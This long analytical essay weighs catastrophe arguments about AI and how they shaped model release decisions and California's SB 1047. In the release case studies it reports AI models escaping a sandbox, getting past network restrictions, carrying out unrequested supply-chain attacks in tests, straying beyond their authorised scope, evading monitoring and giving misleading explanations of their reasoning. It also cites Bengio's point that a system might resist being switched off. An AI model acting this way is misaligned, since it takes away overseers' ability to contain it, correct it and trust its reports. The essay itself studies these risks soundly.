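Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), applies precaution to AI systems that would match or outperform human experts at almost any mental task. Nobody knows how to make sure such systems do what their developers intend. Since the result could be as bad as human extinction, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He thinks most reassuring arguments are intuitions without a chain of reasoning.

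If Bengio had stopped there, Manson's objection would apply, because nobody can prove that a restriction is harmless either. But he also describes how the harm could happen. Developers can specify only approximately what a system must not do. If the system can't easily reach its goal within those limits, it will look for loopholes, much as a company's lawyers look for legal ways to avoid paying a tax. A system with the goal of staying on might also try to prevent people from switching it off. Companies have a motive to accept these risks, since they would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. This is enough to make the threat plausible in Resnik's sense, but not to show how probable it is.

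Bengio accepts that slowing down has downsides, and suggests that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later. Cancer kills about 10 million of the world's 8 billion people each year. Suppose slowing down would postpone a complete cure by one year. If that delay removed the whole risk of extinction, it would be expected to save more lives than it lost as long as the risk was above about 0.13%. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 2.5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, so on these assumptions only the experts should accept the delay. The threshold would be much lower if we also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction.

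The calculation depends heavily on what people would do with the year. The pause might remove much more than a twentieth of the risk if developers spent it on safety research, but almost none if only one country paused.

Bengio's other main point is that a government that waits for proof may be unable to act on it in time, because laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up and nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build up their ability to oversee AI now, because this takes years and AI may transform society within ten. This is a strong argument for hiring experts and writing emergency powers with clear limits, but a weaker one for using those powers today.

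### The case for resilience

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They doubt that anyone can fill in the formula. They object to the probabilities, and they also argue that we don't know what a restriction would do and might even be wrong about whether it raises or lowers the risk. In the version of the formula with a catastrophe on each side, their argument implies that q could be as large as rp.

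Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals speculative in this sense. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail early. They regard a system that hides its intentions as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

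Governments should therefore try to reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend funding research into how criminals actually use AI, tracking failures, and treating the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. The asteroid comparison partly supports their case, but astronomers had seven years and could watch from a safe distance. With AI, some of the most informative observations may require building the system that people are worried about.

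Their main recommendation is resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this with "the false comfort of prediction". Many of the measures would help however AI turns out, including early warning systems, serious-incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Checking orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. A fairly low probability of harm is enough to justify these measures because they are fairly cheap and work against several risks at once.

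Resilience has drawbacks too, and the case for it is weaker when a harm would leave nobody alive to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their recommendations could backfire. Encouraging open-weight models would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend encouraging these models cautiously and being ready to change course.

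They reject most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In the formula, they think r is small and C keeps growing. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) estimates that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access would delay the spread of the same capabilities by months at best. Enforcing the restriction for longer would take steadily harsher measures, and a society that relied on it would be badly exposed when it failed.

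The essay proposes a higher standard of justification for "extraordinary" interventions, which have three marks: they act on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who aren't causing the harm, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, an emergency order against open-weight models would need much more support than an ordinary law requiring developers to report accidents. Unlike the formula, the standard takes into account that two equally burdensome restrictions can give a government very different amounts of arbitrary power. But it can't be absolute, because if a harm is irreversible, a restriction imposed after the harm has been demonstrated comes too late.

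Narayanan and Kapoor also make a slippery slope argument. They argue that if supporters of restrictions won't say where they would stop, it is reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing as AI improves. This is plausible because each restriction becomes less effective as the technology gets cheaper, which creates pressure for a stricter one. The history they cite is mixed evidence for the argument. The American government restricted encryption software in the 1990s and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions.

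The two sides disagree less about a short delay for testing than their general positions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. A software company may need only a few months to repair the flaws a new model can find. Bengio wants much more than a short delay. A government that can't decide between the two sides could adopt the delay now and announce in advance what evidence would change it. For example, it might extend the delay if a new laboratory trial found that a model doubles novices' success, and drop it if two such trials, each large enough to detect a doubling, found no effect.

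## How have catastrophe arguments shaped model releases?

In February 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the weights of GPT-2, a model that wrote text by predicting one word after another. Developers have since restricted several other models because of what people might do with them, and lately also because of what the models might do by themselves. Most of the arguments for these decisions concern harms far smaller than human extinction. They connect a release to one kind of attack or deception, and the developer usually has test results for at least one step in the argument.

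### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, it could continue for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would publish a research paper and a much smaller version, and keep the full model to itself because of the risk of misuse. Written as a chain, its argument was roughly this:

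1. OpenAI publishes the full model.
2. Propagandists, spammers and fraudsters use it to write false news stories, abusive posts and phishing emails.
3. Because the text costs them almost nothing, they produce far more of it than before.
4. The public faces more deception than it can recognise.

Falling costs drive the risk in this argument. The writing samples OpenAI published from the model give step 2 some support, but OpenAI had no measurements for steps 3 and 4. It called its decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

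*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed complaints from many unimpressed researchers, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to get attention. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, made a better objection in an interview with The Verge. He said that people who spread false stories mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the writing seldom holds them back. Spam filters also check where a message comes from, so they can still block a well-written one. If Rao was right, step 3 fails, because producing text was never the hard part of the operation.

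Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked for Nvidia, argued that withholding GPT-2 would keep it from the people most likely to find countermeasures, while doing little to stop the most dangerous users. Most university researchers couldn't afford to rebuild the model, but a government running a propaganda campaign easily could.

Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that publishing the full model would be irreversible. He also said that OpenAI had meant to warn about a broader class of increasingly capable text generators, and should have distinguished more clearly between that class and GPT-2. This second argument supports working out rules for publication, as OpenAI also proposed. It supports withholding GPT-2 only if GPT-2 is itself dangerous, or if it is worth practicing withholding models before a dangerous one exists.

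The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model partly on the practical ground that developers have to get used to considering misuse. It also answered people who pointed out that Photoshop had not ruined public trust, arguing that fake material had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

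OpenAI then published the model in four sizes over nine months. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the full size and the May version about a quarter. In August, when a half-size version was already public, OpenAI announced that it planned to publish the full model within a few months. It said that misuse of the half-size version or a bad finding by one of its research partners could change the plan. This was good practice, because OpenAI told everyone in advance what evidence would affect the release.

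### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no cases of anyone using it for either. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Propagandists have good reason to hide their use of a text generator, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The search also covered only the smaller versions of GPT-2.

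The other findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which confirms that step 2 was possible. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that this wasn't good enough to use alone. For example, if 1% of posts on a website come from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, only 16% of the posts it flags will be GPT-2's.

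Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the text from each model. They gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07. OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest models made it more inclined to publish. That 0.19-point difference covers only the last step, from the half-size version that OpenAI had made public just three months earlier. The increase from the quarter-size version to the full model was 0.84 points.

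The delay probably prevented very little. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and only some of them were also releasing it in stages. Suppose the delay cost $5 million in lost research, and the feared wave of disinformation would have cost $1 billion. By the threshold formula, if the delay removed 10% of the risk, it was worth its cost when the chance of that wave was above 5%. If it removed only 1% because other groups had the model, the chance had to be above 50%.

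Anyone could download GPT-2 from November 2019, and nobody appears to have traced a major disinformation campaign to it since, so the warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm. The delay was still defensible in February 2019 because it was short, OpenAI could end it at any time, and OpenAI didn't yet know how quickly others would catch up.

A larger drawback of GPT-2's staged release was the press coverage. OpenAI had told journalists about the model's failures, but newspapers ran headlines about an AI so powerful that OpenAI had to lock it away. Anyone who remembered those headlines and then tried GPT-2 had a reason to discount the next warning.

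*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Claude Opus 4: when a developer has to rule danger out

By May 2025, developers had written rules for release decisions. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability thresholds and the safeguards required for models that reached them. For its new model, Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

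Anthropic explained that the policy required stricter safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The second condition reversed the usual burden of proof, because Anthropic had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, even if no critic had shown that the model was dangerous. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, and it released the model with them in place.

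The evidence came from several kinds of tests, which didn't all agree. The most relevant was a trial in which, according to Anthropic, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude. *Claude 4*, an online primer, reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those without it scored 25%, each with a margin of 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

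With a control score of 25%, the other group would have reached the limit of 2.8 times that score at 70%. It scored 63%, and the difference is about half the margin of error. At the extremes of both groups' margins, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Nobody could have said with confidence whether it was above or below 2.8, so "cannot rule out" was a fair description of this result.

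Other results appear in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, compared with 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time. But Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the limit of 27 and an earlier model's score of 18. Anthropic thought the grading of this test was unreliable. On a test of practical virology, the previous model had already beaten the human experts, so a high score could no longer distinguish a worrying model from earlier ones.

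Anthropic had ruled out the danger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier, and it also ruled it out for Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio in the trial was 1.70. The same rule produced different results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which launched together, so the statement about Opus 4 carried some information.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described the feared attacker as a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish how it thought such a person might proceed, since the details could help him, but outsiders were left unable to check whether the tests covered the skills he would lack. Specialists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte had contributed, but they were working with Anthropic.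 Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, publicly asked whether such tests measure the risk of amateurs building biological weapons at all.

The precautions were modest. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations and block a narrow range of information about weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights and offered rewards to people who found ways past the safeguards. It focused on bypasses that work reliably across many questions, because it expected an attacker to need help many times over a long period. The classifiers sometimes block harmless questions and need some extra computing power, but vetted researchers can get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. A weak argument can justify measures like these, but the same evidence would not have justified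 withholding the model.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

### ChatGPT agent: small gains that add up

Two months after Claude Opus 4 came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but would treat it as High.

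OpenAI gave a reason that Anthropic hadn't. OpenAI's previous models had been close to the threshold, and the company believed that several recent improvements together could push a model over it, even if each looked minor. A fixed threshold helps only if the developer can measure how far a model is from it, and OpenAI's tests didn't measure that.

ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human expert. It scored higher than any earlier model on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Outside specialists who tried to use it to design new biological threats found no significant advantage over existing resources.

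SecureBio was more worried. It chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set, but the result does show that searching gave the agent a new capability. The agent did worse than o3 in two of SecureBio's other tests, but those low scores are poor evidence of safety because it had begun answering after about 15 seconds instead of doing long searches, apparently due to a product change.

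OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend a few hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could save a trained researcher days of reading. They also found errors that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They expected a beginner to need practical laboratory skills that the model couldn't provide.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak said in a post on X that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's safeguards included refusals, automatic flagging and expert review of suspicious requests. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. NTI was judging the policy, and its praise adds no evidence about the model.

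OpenAI didn't apply the same caution to every risk. In cybersecurity, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, and OpenAI left it below the High threshold. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards, it repeated the biological warning in nearly the same words. If every new model gets the warning, readers learn less from each warning. However, we would also expect repeated warnings if models were near the threshold and still improving.

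The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer was too small to settle how much such models help novices, so it is still unclear whether either company's precaution was necessary. Both companies could keep selling their models in the meantime, so an unnecessary precaution would have done them fairly little harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of publicity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. Only about 50 partners got access, through Project Glasswing. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase among them.

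The argument for restricting such a model is that, if it can find serious flaws in software, a public release would give that ability to attackers and defenders on the same day. Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair all of them and get the repairs to their customers. If large software companies have the model first, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers start looking. The weakest step is the assumption that attackers won't soon get a similar model elsewhere. If they will, the restriction gives the companies extra time but little else, and its value depends on how they use that time.

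Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve the public, and who benefits when a few dominant companies get the best models.

These suspicions are partly testable because each implies different outcomes. If a shortage of computing power was the real reason for limiting access, Anthropic should have widened access once it had more capacity, whether or not the software flaws had been fixed. If publicity was the reason, partners should have found the model less impressive than the announcement suggested. Google and Microsoft develop competing models, so they would have had little reason to keep quiet about that. A developer can also have both a commercial motive and a dangerous model.

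Some outside evidence soon followed. METR measured the length of software tasks that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more, which is beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that results on its cybersecurity tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. These results count against the idea that the claims were only marketing, but they don't show how many attacks a public release would have caused.

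The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model. Officials may have been relying on what Anthropic had told them, in which case their warnings don't independently confirm the announcement.

The system card described the incident that people remembered. During a test, Mythos escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and a researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was eating a sandwich in a park. The incident is evidence about whether developers can contain such a model, a problem they face whether or not they release it. It is much weaker evidence that criminals would use the model against banks, which was the reason for keeping it from the public.

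### Claude Fable 5: a government suspension

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, was suspended for about 18 days after a US government directive, and researchers published an open letter about the case. Unlike a permanent restriction, a suspension that has ended can be checked against what changed while it was in force. If officials ordered it because of something the model could do, something should have changed before they lifted it, such as a new safeguard or a test showing that the danger was smaller than they had thought. If nothing changed, either the suspension was unnecessary or it ended too early.

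Outsiders can apply this test only if they know why the order was issued and why it was lifted. That makes publishing those reasons more important for a government's order than for a company's decision about its own product.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, 25 days later, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

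It began releasing the model two days later, even though the model had reached the highest level of danger in the framework. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The argument for the release depended on these safeguards working, much as the argument for withholding Mythos had depended on what attackers would do.

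Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. This weakens the reassurance from any test that relies on watching what the model does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters."

On 28 September, the AI Security Institute published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The testers switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an attack nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. This is among the best evidence in any of these cases because a government body produced it and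 compared two models on the same task. The public version has classifiers, so 29.2% may not be the rate ordinary users would see.

That same day, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could reach this decision without a theory about terrorists or superintelligence, because even rare failures add up when a model is widely used. If a model exceeds its instructions in one task out of 10,000 and customers give it a million tasks a day, it will do so about a hundred times a day, and some of those cases will matter.

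The argument is strong because OpenAI has already seen the behaviour it is worried about. The argument still assumes that the model would behave in ordinary use much as it did in the tests, and outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of the results. But OpenAI had little apparent commercial motive to exaggerate, since it gave up a product.

OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions. The unwire.hk article *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company disclosed those dates on 18 November, along with a new rule that frontier models must train in environments cut off from the internet.

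By then OpenAI was already selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It had released the model on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, for professional use and for building into other products. To judge the postponement, we need to know whether GPT-6.2 passed each test that GPT-6.1 failed, and whether OpenAI changed the tests or the pass mark. If the results improved a great deal under the same tests and pass mark, the postponement worked as a delay should.

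### Why these arguments are shorter than Carlsmith's

Carlsmith used six premises to argue from AI development to an existential catastrophe. Developers relied on far fewer in their release decisions, because each stopped at a point it could test and wrote a rule about that point.

| Model | What someone measured | What the argument still assumed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | How credible people found its text, after the decision to withhold it | Bad writing was holding propagandists back | Release in four stages |
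| Claude Opus 4 | How much it improved novices' plans | Better plans would lead to working weapons | Extra safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | Small gains on some biology tests | The gains added up to real help for a novice | Extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability on software and cybersecurity tasks | Attackers would use it before defenders had repaired their software | About 50 partners |
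| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity ability at OpenAI's highest level | Safeguards on the public version would hold | Full abilities for a few testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within its authorised scope | It would behave similarly in ordinary use | No release |

A safety framework like Anthropic's tests only one step in the argument, whether a person with ill intent gets help he couldn't get otherwise. The risk still depends on the later steps. In the earlier example about publishing weights, which used made-up figures, the chance of an outbreak that kills very many people was 0.57%. If new tests raised the estimate for the tested step from 30% to 60%, the total would rise to about 1.1%. The tests can show that the risk has doubled, but not whether it started at one in 200 or one in 20,000. Whoever wrote the company's threshold assumed a starting risk, and the frameworks would be easier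 to judge if developers published that assumption.

One advantage of the short arguments is that people can find out fairly soon if the arguments are wrong. A trial of novices takes days or weeks, while Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070. The short arguments also support smaller measures. None of the six decisions depended on a claim that AI would end civilisation, so someone who rejects that claim can still accept all six.

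### The unreleased models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could ever safely release some of the models they were developing. The report drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* (2026), they described tests in which the models had become difficult or impossible to control. Some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them.

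The employees' argument has more steps than the ones behind earlier releases. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so the models learn to get them even when that means bypassing a safeguard. More capable models do this better and hide it better. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) reports that he added that beyond that point, many existing controls would effectively become meaningless.

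Walton would call this a compressed argument. It describes a loss of control but doesn't say what the models would then do, or how much damage would follow. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had named an outcome when he resigned in September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was not a marketing stunt, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon's motive is hard to fault, since NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. His sincerity supports the claim that people at Anthropic are afraid, but whether they are right to be depends on the same uncertain steps as Carlsmith's argument.

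The two dozen sources are good evidence that the discussions took place. They are weaker evidence of the danger, because they attended the same meetings and read the same test results and so did not judge it independently.

Both companies replied without denying the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that Anthropic had postponed a stage of training and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither company announced a general halt. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them.

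The internal models Anthropic mentioned can pose a risk even if they are never released. Keeping GPT-2 private in 2019 removed whatever risk OpenAI's copy posed, because the danger came entirely from the people who might use it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a developer's own test. Suppose there is a 2% chance that outsiders would use a new model to cause a disaster, and a separate 1% chance that it would cause one during its developer's private use. Withholding the model removes about two thirds of the risk. Only halting its training or containing it better would reduce the rest, and some of Axios's sources wanted training to stop. Halting training would be a much bigger sacrifice than delaying a release, so justifying it requires a better-supported estimate of that 1%.

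The companies were reportedly also discussing a middle course, in which they would offer their strongest models only for particular purposes such as mathematics and science. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, said they had verified the proof.

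That proof is good evidence that the unreleased models are very capable, and people who distrust Anthropic can check it. They can't check the claims about hidden reasoning, because the November reports included no test results. The companies could publish how often a model's explanation differed from what it had done, and how that rate changed from one model to the next. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said after the report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. If the employees testify, lawmakers should ask them for those figures.

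## How have catastrophe arguments shaped AI regulation?

A law restricts every developer it covers, including those who reject the argument behind it, whereas a developer that withholds a model restricts only itself and can quickly reverse its decision. Legislators also usually vote without seeing developers' test results. California's SB 1047 is an unusually well-documented example because both sides put their arguments in writing and the bill's author amended it during the debate.

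Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, be able to shut down any copies they controlled, test whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final version in August by about three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

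### From untested models to mass casualties

Supporters seldom set out their argument step by step. Pieced together from their letters, it is roughly this:

1. Companies are racing to build more capable models and have no legal duty to test them for severe dangers.
2. One of these models becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or to do great damage by itself.
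3. Its developer releases it without adequate safeguards, because competition outweighs a voluntary promise.
4. Someone uses it, or it acts by itself, and many people die.

So the state should require tests and reasonable precautions.

Few people disputed step 1. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees described companies racing to build AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Step 2 was a forecast. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted current and former employees of several AI companies, who wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". The early RAND and OpenAI experiments with chatbots gave this forecast little support.

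Opponents used this gap. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. This argument from ignorance is weak here because, according to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet used 10²⁶ operations. The absence of attacks with weaker models was therefore poor evidence about the models the bill would cover.

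For step 3, supporters could cite a motive but no example of a company acting on it. The largest developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that companies might abandon such promises when their leaders changed or competition grew.

He also used the promises to argue that the bill would cost developers little. The two points are in tension. If companies would keep their promises without the law, it would cost them little but prevent almost nothing, and if they wouldn't, it would prevent more but cost more. The best answer is probably that most companies would keep their promises and one might not, so the law would mainly burden the company that would otherwise break them.

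In the supporters' most prominent letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four professors called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, without giving a probability. They added that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should have no objection to being held accountable for them. This is a bad argument, because even a company that is certain its model is harmless has to pay for the tests, the auditor and the lawyers. But the professors also made a testable prediction that rejecting the bill would look like an even clearer mistake "within a year", once more capable models came out.

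The bill was worded more carefully than some of its defenders' arguments. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal risk test.

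### Jail, open source and China

Opponents predicted three different disasters. In the first, founders go to prison and others stop founding AI companies. In the second, developers become liable for what strangers do with their models, so they stop publishing weights, which startups and researchers depend on. In the third, developers leave California or slow down, and China takes the lead in AI.

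The argument that developers could go to prison was based on a clause in early versions of the bill, which required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model wouldn't count.

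The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of this argument. Executives would have had to swear to judgements about how likely and how large a harm might be, and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This version is much easier to believe because it assumes only that lawyers would be cautious, not that founders would be jailed.

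The shutdown duty in the bill's final text applied only to models "controlled by a developer". Wiener said that he had always meant this and had amended the bill to make it clear. The limit addressed the weaker version of the open-source argument, which was that nobody could publish weights under a law requiring a "kill switch", since a developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

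The stronger version concerned liability. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. The bill's final text required developers to consider what people could do with modified copies, including copies without safeguards. The bill was meant to make it illegal to publish the weights of a model that would materially help someone cause mass deaths, and it probably would have. It would still have allowed the release of harmless models, though a cautious developer that couldn't tell whether its model was harmless might have kept the weights private anyway. Lofgren's prediction depended on how many developers were in that position, and she gave no evidence about the number.

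| Opponents' claim | Final text | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Founders could go to prison for misjudging a risk | No new criminal liability | False of the final text, exaggerated about earlier ones |
| The shutdown duty would end open-weight releases | Only copies the developer controls | False |
| Liability would end open-weight releases | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | True of sufficiently dangerous models, speculative about others |
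| The bill would catch startups | At least $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one | Unlikely for most startups |
| Developers would leave California | Nothing in the definition of "developer" about location | Uncertain law, weak evidence |
| China would take the lead | No provision directly relevant | Depends on the claims above |

Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill to cover more startups over time. It counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cited an estimate that training runs were growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the successor to a model at 3 × 10²⁵ would pass the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ within about a year. But the bill covered a new model only if it also cost over $100 million to train, and computing gets cheaper. The firm replied that many AI startups had raised more than that, which doesn't show that they would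 spend it on training one model.

Wiener responded to the concern that developers would leave California by saying the bill would apply to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no condition about doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. A court might have had to decide whether the bill covered developers based elsewhere. As evidence that companies would move, the firm cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in states such as Texas and North Carolina. Even if AI developers had also moved to other states, the United States would not have lost anything to China.

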